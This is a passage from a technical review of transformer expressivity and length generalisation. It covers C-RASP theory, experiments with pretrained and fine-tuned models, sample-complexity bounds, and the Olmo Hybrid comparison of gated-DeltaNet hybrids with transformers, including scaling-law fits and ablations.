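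The first language has a program. The b's are one ahead of the a's after both the first and the third letter of bbaa, and the program has to tell these two positions apart. It can do so by comparing how many times the b's lead has grown from one to two with how many times it has shrunk from one to zero. Each happens once in every bbaa and never in ab, so the two counts are equal after the first letter and differ by one after the third. In the second language, the a's are one ahead after the first and third letters of aabb. But their lead also shrinks from one to zero at the end of every ab, so the difference between the counts grows with each ab and no longer tells the two positions apart. No other program works for this language. Transformers' ability to handle longer strings differs sharply between the two languages.

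In the main experiment, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on each of 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages with a C-RASP program, but on the others it collapsed soon after strings exceeded the training length. They found the same pattern on 50 more complex languages when they trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Training on ten times as much data did not change the pattern.

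These results show what training can achieve more than what it usually achieves. Among the settings that gave perfect accuracy on short strings, the researchers chose those that did best on the longest test strings. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing as a result, because they occurred even with the most favourable settings. The same selection makes the successes less impressive, although they persisted when the researchers averaged over the five best runs with perfect accuracy on short strings.

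The set-up also suited the theory, because the transformers had no position vectors and learned to predict the state of a finite-state machine after every symbol. The transformers in FLaRe, which had to classify whole strings, did poorly on repetitions of 01 and on nested brackets of limited depth, even though both languages have C-RASP programs. Yang, Veseli and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with a 2025 study by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell, whose transformers also classified strings and failed on languages that C-RASP includes. They suspect that the results differ partly because that study tested few such languages and partly because its task was different. C-RASP therefore seems to predict length generalisation better when the training signal includes the intermediate states.

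C-RASP predicts more than the circuit classes because it excludes solutions that exist but depend on growing position numbers or on weights that must change with length. It also predicts that transformers will struggle to generalise on the lamp task, as they do. Sensitivity accounts for the difficulty of parity but not of this task, where average sensitivity stays small at every length because only the last press and the waits after it affect the answer.

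### Does pretraining remove the weaknesses?

The networks in these tests were small and learned a single task from scratch. Large language models have many more layers and have already trained on vast amounts of text, so the same limits might not matter for them. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using retrieval and copying tasks.

In the retrieval tasks, a model receives a text and a query symbol and must return a neighbour of that symbol. In the text e c a f b c d with the query c, the symbol to the right of the first c is a, and the symbol to the right of the last c is d. C-RASP with positional operations can find the neighbour of the first occurrence but not of the last, which poses the same difficulty as the lamp problem. It can copy a text only when no symbol repeats. In theory, retrieving the left neighbour should be as easy as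 retrieving the right one, and copying backwards as easy as copying forwards.

Veitsman and colleagues prompted versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with up to 70 billion weights, on inputs of up to 50 symbols. The results differed from the theory in several ways:

- The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, so pretraining had hidden this predicted weakness at short lengths.
- They did poorly at retrieving the neighbour of a first occurrence, although the theory counts this as learnable.
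- They were better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards.

The copying weakness reappeared when the models copied longer texts, paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised placeholder Latin. Their errors began almost exclusively where the theory predicts difficulty, at tokens that had different successors elsewhere in the paragraph. The errors were only occasional, however, and the models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

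Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on each task, using inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on lengths from 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, which suggests that it came from pretraining rather than the architecture. The model reached perfect accuracy on all the tasks inside the class, including retrieval from the first occurrence, but its accuracy dropped on retrieval from the last occurrence and on copying with repeated symbols.

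So pretraining changed which abilities were easy to elicit, but neither pretraining nor fine-tuning gave the model a solution that generalises to longer inputs on the tasks outside the class. The fine-tuning evidence comes from one model, which is small by current standards. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limits still matter for models trained on very long texts, which receive few inputs longer than those in training.

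### New names and written reasoning

C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, but longer inputs often contain new names. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends it to C\*-RASP, in which a program can check whether two names match without a rule for each name. The paper applies this to checking whether a sequence of actions is valid and reaches a goal, where longer plans can involve more objects than any plan in training.

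They proved that C\*-RASP can do this if actions only make facts true, because a fact then holds if it held at the start or at least one action has made it true. It can also do this if every listed effect of an action changes something, as with the lamp that changes state at every press. For unrestricted plans, some cases are at least as hard as finding the last switch press. If an action's effect may depend on the current state, some cases also require computing parity. Sarrof and colleagues' experiments on several planning domains agreed with these results.

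A transformer that writes enough intermediate reasoning steps can simulate any computer program, but Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) showed in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the guarantee of length generalisation does not extend that far. If a C-RASP program with positional operations can generate the reasoning steps from a fixed vocabulary, the problem is in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, tracking five objects is therefore outside the guarantee even with written steps.

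The difficulties are again copying and finding the last occurrence. A simulated computer has to look up the latest value of a memory cell, which may have changed many times in the steps written so far. Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving each cell its own marker, a *signpost* token, and recording only changes, with the old and new values. Because every entry is a real change, counting the entries is enough to find the current value. If the record for cell 17 contains "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", the changes to 1 outnumber the changes away from 1, so the cell now holds 1. With a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, the written steps can simulate any computer program, and their number grows only in proportion to the program's running time.

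The format also helped in practice. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems of up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. On parity, the usual written steps failed on longer inputs, while a format that records changes worked at twice the training length. For 1101, this format writes "even, odd, even, odd", with one token to start and one for each 1. It stops by comparing counts. On tracking five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the old and new values improved the results. Prompts with numbers as signposts generally helped three pretrained models, although only on problems of up to length 30.

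### How long and how many

The theorem about C-RASP guarantees that some training length N₀ is enough but does not give its value. Two programs can agree on many strings before they differ. For example, if A and B are the numbers of a's and b's in a string, a program that checks whether A > B and one that checks whether 1000·A > 1001·B agree on every string shorter than 2,001 symbols. They first differ when there are 1,001 a's and 1,000 b's.

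Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two layers, so the required length grows faster than any computable function of program size. For any equation in whole numbers, they construct a program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation, and that accepts at least one string for every solution. If a sufficient length were computable, running the program on all strings up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no procedure can do this for every equation.

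This is a worst case, and a better bound holds for a restricted class. Transformers whose numbers all have fixed precision match a fragment of C-RASP that cannot compute majority. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, for this fragment, training strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough for length generalisation, and that some programs need strings that long.

For a particular program and training set, one can sometimes check whether the examples determine the solution. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language related to RASP, with its own compiler. If part of a program can be removed without changing any answer on the training set, the compiled transformer has weights that can change without affecting those answers. Nothing in the training data then favours the values that work on other inputs, even if the data include every intermediate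 step of the algorithm.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP constructions to bound how many training examples are needed, which is a separate question from how long they must be. It replaces gradient descent with a learner that draws random weights until the network fits all the training examples. Suppose each weight has Q possible values, and setting M of the weights correctly is enough to make the network run the right program, whatever the other weights are. A random draw then gives a network that runs the right program with probability at least Q⁻ᴹ. A network that errs on more than a share ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Once N is somewhat larger than (M/ε)·ln Q, networks that run the right program greatly outnumber these inaccurate networks among those that fit the examples.

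With 10,000 fixed weights, 256 possible values for each and an error of 1%, the bound is about 5.5 million examples. For a transformer with L layers and width d, the number of fixed weights, M, grows in proportion to L·d, while the total number of weights grows as L·d². The other weights do not have to take particular values, so a wide network needs fewer examples than its size suggests. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran no experiments, and their bound covers only new strings from the same source as the training strings, so it guarantees nothing about longer strings.

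*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) combines the two questions for transformers with fixed precision. Its bounds show that longer training strings can replace an enormous number of short ones. One of the test tasks is to detect whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet has occurred. If the letters are random, only about three in a million strings of length 15 contain all 15 letters, so almost no training example of that length shows what happens when the alphabet is complete. At length 50, about 60% of strings contain all 15.

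Their experiments used ordinary training and tested the networks on strings five times as long as the training strings. Training on longer strings substantially reduced the number of examples required. Tasks that need a larger transformer required both longer training strings and more examples. The size of the trained network had little effect, less than the bounds suggest. The bounds predict how the requirements grow, but they contain constants that depend on how many values a number in the network can take. With the 32-bit numbers of ordinary training, these constants are too large for the bounds to give a realistic training length or number of examples for any particular task.

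## A controlled comparison at scale: Olmo Hybrid

C-RASP can predict how well a transformer trained on a single task will handle longer inputs, but a language model learns a vast number of tasks at once from ordinary text, and nobody has a list of them. To find out whether a more expressive architecture makes a better language model, researchers have to train models with more and less expressive architectures and compare them. Merrill and colleagues, led from the Allen Institute for AI, did this in April 2026.

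### The two models

Their baseline is Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer with 6.8 billion weights. In three of every four layers, attention covers only a *sliding window* of the most recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these layers with GDN layers, including the factor 2 that lets them swap stored values, and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. GDN layers need more weights than attention layers of the same shape, so the researchers removed two of the 32 heads. This brought the hybrid to 7.0 billion weights and made it train about as fast as Olmo 3. Both models trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens.

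The two training runs were similar, but the hybrid used a different learning-rate schedule and the improved mix of text used for the larger Olmo 3 32B. Merrill and colleagues report that the trends looked similar early in training when they used the original mix. But better data can raise scores by itself, so they also compared smaller models that differed only in architecture.

### Small programs

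The researchers first tested the theory with four-layer networks on short, Python-like programs that required state tracking over five variables, recall from a list of bits, or state-based recall. For each task and architecture, they tried several training settings and kept the run that did best on the longest inputs, so the results are close to the best that training could find. The table shows accuracy in percent with 128 updates, 128 bits, or both.

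| Network | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23 | 96 | 54 |
| GDN | 100 | 68 | 64 |
| GDN hybrid | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GDN without the factor 2 | 22 | 67 | 57 |
| GDN hybrid without the factor 2 | 36 | 100 | 57 |
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 |

All three columns match the theory, but the results on shorter programs show that the bounds are not the only cause. The transformer scored 51% after four updates and 28% after eight. The TC0 bound cannot explain a failure on four updates, so part of the transformer's weakness must come from the solution that training found. The hybrid without the factor 2 scored 100% after 32 updates and 96% after 64, and it failed to track state only on longer programs.

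### Fewer tokens for the same score

Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. It needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text, and between 19% and 58% fewer on six other benchmarks.

*Mid-training* is a shorter second stage on selected data. The table shows average scores on groups of benchmarks before and after it.

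| Benchmarks | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science and medicine, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid was worse at code after pretraining, although code is the example that motivates the theory. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the code benchmarks test whether models can write programs, whereas state-based recall involves working out what a program does. After mid-training, the hybrid led by 0.8 points on code, but this small lead could easily come from differences between its mid-training and Olmo 3 7B's. The hybrid's mid-training used lightly filtered data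 and a doubled batch size, and the researchers merged the results of two runs.

On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of this difference comes from adapting the hybrid to long texts with a different method; with Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead by three points.

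The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge through further training to follow instructions, but it fell behind in some kinds of reasoning. At the end of that training it scored 73.6 on MMLU against Olmo 3's 69.1, but only 10.1 against 23.5 on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training recipe, which they developed for Olmo 3, suits the hybrid less well. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply under some settings of the software that ran it, and storing the recurrent state with 32 bits per number brought them back to a similar level. Small rounding errors probably build up as the network updates its state thousands of times.

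### Fitting scaling laws

To compare the architectures under equal conditions, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure GDN network and a hybrid at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They measured the loss of each after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per weight. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. They then fitted a standard formula to the 35 measurements for each architecture:

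L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A smaller A means the architecture makes better use of its weights, and a smaller B means it makes better use of its data.

When all five constants could vary, many combinations fitted the data almost equally well, so the estimates were too uncertain to compare. The researchers therefore fixed both exponents at 0.22. B was then 83.7 for the hybrid (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). The intervals do not overlap, so the hybrid learned more from each token. A was similar for the two architectures.

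This fit also gives the hybrid a slightly higher E, 1.597 against 1.569, which is a disadvantage at large scale. With 7 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, the formula predicts losses for the two architectures that differ by only about 0.001, so the advantage in B does not imply that a hybrid of Olmo's size has a lower loss. The fit with free exponents does predict a lower loss for Olmo Hybrid, 2.14 against 2.16 for Olmo 3. The finished models had losses of 2.14 and 2.17.

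A difference this small can equal the gain from training on many more tokens, because loss falls very slowly late in training. Under the formula fitted to the transformer, doubling the data of a 7-billion-weight model from 6 to 12 trillion tokens would lower its loss by only about 0.02.

From the free fit, Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion weights, 1.7 times as many at 7 billion and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The confidence interval at 70 billion runs from 0.7 to 5.8, so the hybrid might need more tokens than the transformer at that size. Of the six sizes they list, only 3 billion has an interval entirely above 1.

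The projection also implies an unusually short training run for a large model. Its target loss is 2.474, the lowest that any model in the study reached. A transformer with 70 billion weights would reach it with only 9 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 32B was trained on 5.5 trillion. So the factor of 1.9 may not apply to a training run of normal length.

Comparing models by total computation gives a similar result. At 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which is within the range of the trained models, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.04 to 0.10 lower than the transformer's. At 10²² operations, the best estimates of the loss are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's. Training Olmo Hybrid took about 2.6·10²³ operations.

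### From missing functions to higher loss

It is easy to see why a network that tracks swaps should do better on programs that swap variables, but MMLU questions hardly ever require this. Merrill and colleagues propose a link that builds on the *quantization model*, which Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2023 to explain why loss falls so smoothly. It makes these assumptions:

- Predicting text consists of a large number of separate tasks, and each token depends on exactly one of them. At any time, the model has either learned a task or not.
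- The k-th most common task accounts for a share of the tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some α above 0.
- A task becomes learnable once the training data have included enough tokens that depend on it. The model learns these tasks in order of frequency and spends some of its weights on each, until it has none left.

Learning one task lowers the loss by a small jump, and many such jumps add up to a smooth curve.

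Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture cannot express some share ε of the tasks, and that common and rare tasks are equally likely to be inexpressible. The loss on a token is L₀ until the model learns the token's task. Learning the task lowers this loss by Δ if the architecture can express the task, and by Δ′ ≤ Δ if it can only approximate it. An inexpressible task may also take more weights and more training tokens to learn, as in the argument that a network without the right algorithm needs a large lookup table.

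With unlimited weights and data, the model learns every task as well as it can, and the remaining loss is

L∞ = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′.

Suppose that L₀ is 5, Δ is 3 and Δ′ is 2. An architecture that cannot express 20% of the tasks ends with a loss of 5 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.2. If a more expressive architecture reduces that share to 10%, the loss is 5 − 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.1. If Δ′ equals Δ, both architectures end at 2, and expressivity affects only how much data and how many weights the model needs to reach that loss.

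Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference between the architectures in E or A, so they think that this last case fits their measurements best, with inexpressible tasks that take more tokens but no more weights. One can then calculate how many more tokens. The theory makes the data coefficient proportional to

1 − ε + ε(T′/T)^β,

where T and T′ are the numbers of relevant tokens needed to learn an expressible and an inexpressible task. The transformer's fitted B is 13% higher than the hybrid's. With β = 0.22, and if the hybrid can express everything, a transformer that cannot express 10% of the tasks would need nearly 50 times as many tokens for each of those. If it cannot express 1% of them, it would need about 180,000 times as many. Long sequences of order-dependent updates are probably rare in ordinary text, so the explanation needs either a very large penalty for them or many other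 tasks that transformers cannot express.

The best-fitting version also weakens the link to MMLU. In the general theory, a more expressive architecture uses fewer weights on the hard tasks, leaving more for tasks that both architectures can express. If inexpressible tasks take no more weights than others, this advantage disappears. It is also hard to see how a model could store a much larger lookup table without using more weights.

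The theorem that greater expressivity lowers the loss follows almost directly from the assumption that inexpressible tasks require more resources. Nobody has measured how large ε is for a real architecture and real text. Merrill and colleagues present the theory as a plausible explanation and warn against relying on its exact numbers.

### Removing the expressive parts

If expressivity causes the better scaling, hybrids with less expressive recurrent layers should scale worse. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training more variants in the same way as the models in the scaling study. The table shows how many bits per byte each model needed to encode the correct answers to mathematics, code and general questions (lower is better). The second column shows whether the architecture can track five objects at every length, assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1.

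| Architecture | Can it track five objects? | 190M weights | 760M weights | 1B weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| GDN | yes | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| GDN without the factor 2 | unknown | 0.893 | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | no | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| GDN hybrid | yes | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| GDN hybrid without the factor 2 | unknown | 0.897 | 0.714 | 0.667 |

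The hybrid with layers of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, did worse than the GDN hybrid at every size and fell behind the transformer at the largest size, as the expressivity explanation predicts. However, Mamba-2 and GDN differ in more than expressivity, and the researchers had to add feed-forward layers that Mamba-2 does not normally use.

Removing the factor 2 is a cleaner test because it changes little else. It hardly affected the results. The GDN hybrid with the factor was ahead at four of the seven sizes, and the one without it was ahead at the other three, including the two largest. Among pure GDN networks, the version without the factor was ahead at six of the seven sizes. Yet in the test on long programs, the result had been 100% with the factor and 36% without it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the new result may conflict with their theory.

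They suggest that GDN might be able to solve some NC1-complete problems even without the factor, but this is an open question. Another possibility is that ordinary text rarely requires more than 32 updates, which the hybrid tracked perfectly in the small programs even without the factor. State tracking could then help a language model whether or not it has the factor. The TC0 bound would not explain this benefit, though, because a transformer with enough layers can in principle also handle such short sequences.

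Two other groups obtained related results with different recurrent networks. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) introduces a version of GDN that controls erasing and writing separately. Letting it reverse stored values, as the factor 2 does, raised its best result on combining rearrangements from 18% to 74%, but made no difference to language modelling or retrieval in language models with 1.3 billion weights. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) reports that the same change did improve retrieval in models with 340 million weights, although the theory gives no reason to expect this. An alternative design did better still, and its trained networks did not learn to reverse stored values even though they could have.

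### Mixing neighbouring tokens

The ablations don't rule out causes unrelated to state tracking. For example, GDN layers also mix each token's keys, queries and values with those of the three tokens before it, which Olmo 3's attention layers don't do.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested how much this matters by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. He added *Canon layers*, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. With these layers, a transformer with 8 billion weights reached the plain transformer's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. Canon layers increase the number of weights by less than 0.2% and do not help a transformer track long sequences of swaps.

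He also compared GDN with *gated linear attention*, a simpler recurrent layer that lets the old state fade and adds each new key and value to it, but cannot swap stored values. Without Canon layers, GDN scored higher at every size. With them, the two layers' average scores on 13 benchmarks were within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's extra machinery may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens. He argues that it is easy to show that a network can represent a solution, and that what matters is whether training finds it.

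Local mixing probably doesn't explain all of Olmo Hybrid's advantage, because Mamba-2 layers include it too and the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse. But a change that adds no state tracking saved 30%, which is large compared with the 49% that Merrill and colleagues measured, though the two studies used different data. A transformer with Canon layers would be a better baseline for judging what the recurrent layers contribute.

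Training stability is another possible explanation. Merrill and colleagues counted how often the size of the gradient jumped at least six standard deviations away from its recent average. These jumps became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained, but in Olmo Hybrid they were rarer and their frequency hardly changed. A model that trains more smoothly may learn more from the same data, whatever functions it can express.

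### Other comparisons

Not every study finds that hybrids have a lower loss. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to a transformer and six hybrids, one of them with GDN layers. The loss curves of all seven nearly coincided. The models were small, with at most about 100 million non-embedding weights for most of the study. Half of the hybrids' layers used full attention, and the GDN layers lacked the factor 2.

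These differences do not obviously explain the disagreement. In the ablations by Merrill and colleagues, hybrids with half attention beat the transformer at six of seven sizes, the advantage was large among the smallest models, and the factor made little difference. The number of weights may matter more. Merrill and colleagues gave all architectures the same width and number of layers, so the GDN networks had more weights. Their scaling fits correct for this, but their benchmark table does not. Qiao and colleagues adjusted their models to similar sizes.

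Qiao and colleagues also tested where hybrids keep information from far back in a text. When they limited the recurrent or sliding-window layers to about the last 2,000 tokens, a measure of long-text performance barely changed. Limiting the full attention layers in the same way made it much worse. The recurrent layers in these models therefore stored little information from far back, although their design allowed it. This casts some doubt on Merrill and colleagues' view that the recurrent layers explain Olmo Hybrid's gains on RULER, though Olmo Hybrid is far larger than the models Qiao and colleagues tested.

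Many developers have a reason to build hybrids that does not depend on expressivity. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), hybrids often match or beat attention-only models with relatively few attention layers, and they need fewer resources to run on long texts. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports that this saving grows with model size and text length. Even a sliding-window layer in the Olmo 3 configuration stores 16 MiB per text, about 15 times as much as a GDN layer. The popularity of hybrids is therefore weak evidence that their extra expressivity matters.

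### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

If recurrent layers help by tracking state, they should help most on tokens that depend on state. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, tested this by comparing the losses of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on the same tokens of prose, code and markup.

The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better. In prose, its loss was lower by 0.038 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and by 0.024 on function words, such as articles and prepositions. A difference of 0.04 means the hybrid gave the correct token about a 4% higher probability. Its advantage almost disappeared when the token completed a long sequence that had already appeared in the text, which a model can predict by copying. The advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones.

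In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a given attribute, and the transformer was better at closing an open bracket. These results fit the theory's division of labour between attention and recurrence. But remembering a person's attribute doesn't require applying updates in a particular order, so transformers can do it in principle. Li and Merrill hypothesize, without a direct test, that the gains on content words come from recurrent layers helping the model keep track of the people, objects and events in a text.

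The limit on recall is easier to find in real text. Li and Merrill compared a transformer, a hybrid and a pure GDN network with about a billion weights each. Late in training, the transformer and the GDN network had roughly equal losses over all tokens. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the GDN network's loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than that of the two models with attention. It made up for this with lower loss on content words that the models could not predict by copying.

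Allen-Zhu found a similar weakness in his recurrent models, even though they matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. The models could not reliably recall a person's birth year from a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. The counting argument predicts this kind of weakness, but only on much longer inputs. A handful of birth years takes up only a few dozen bits, so the failure came from training.
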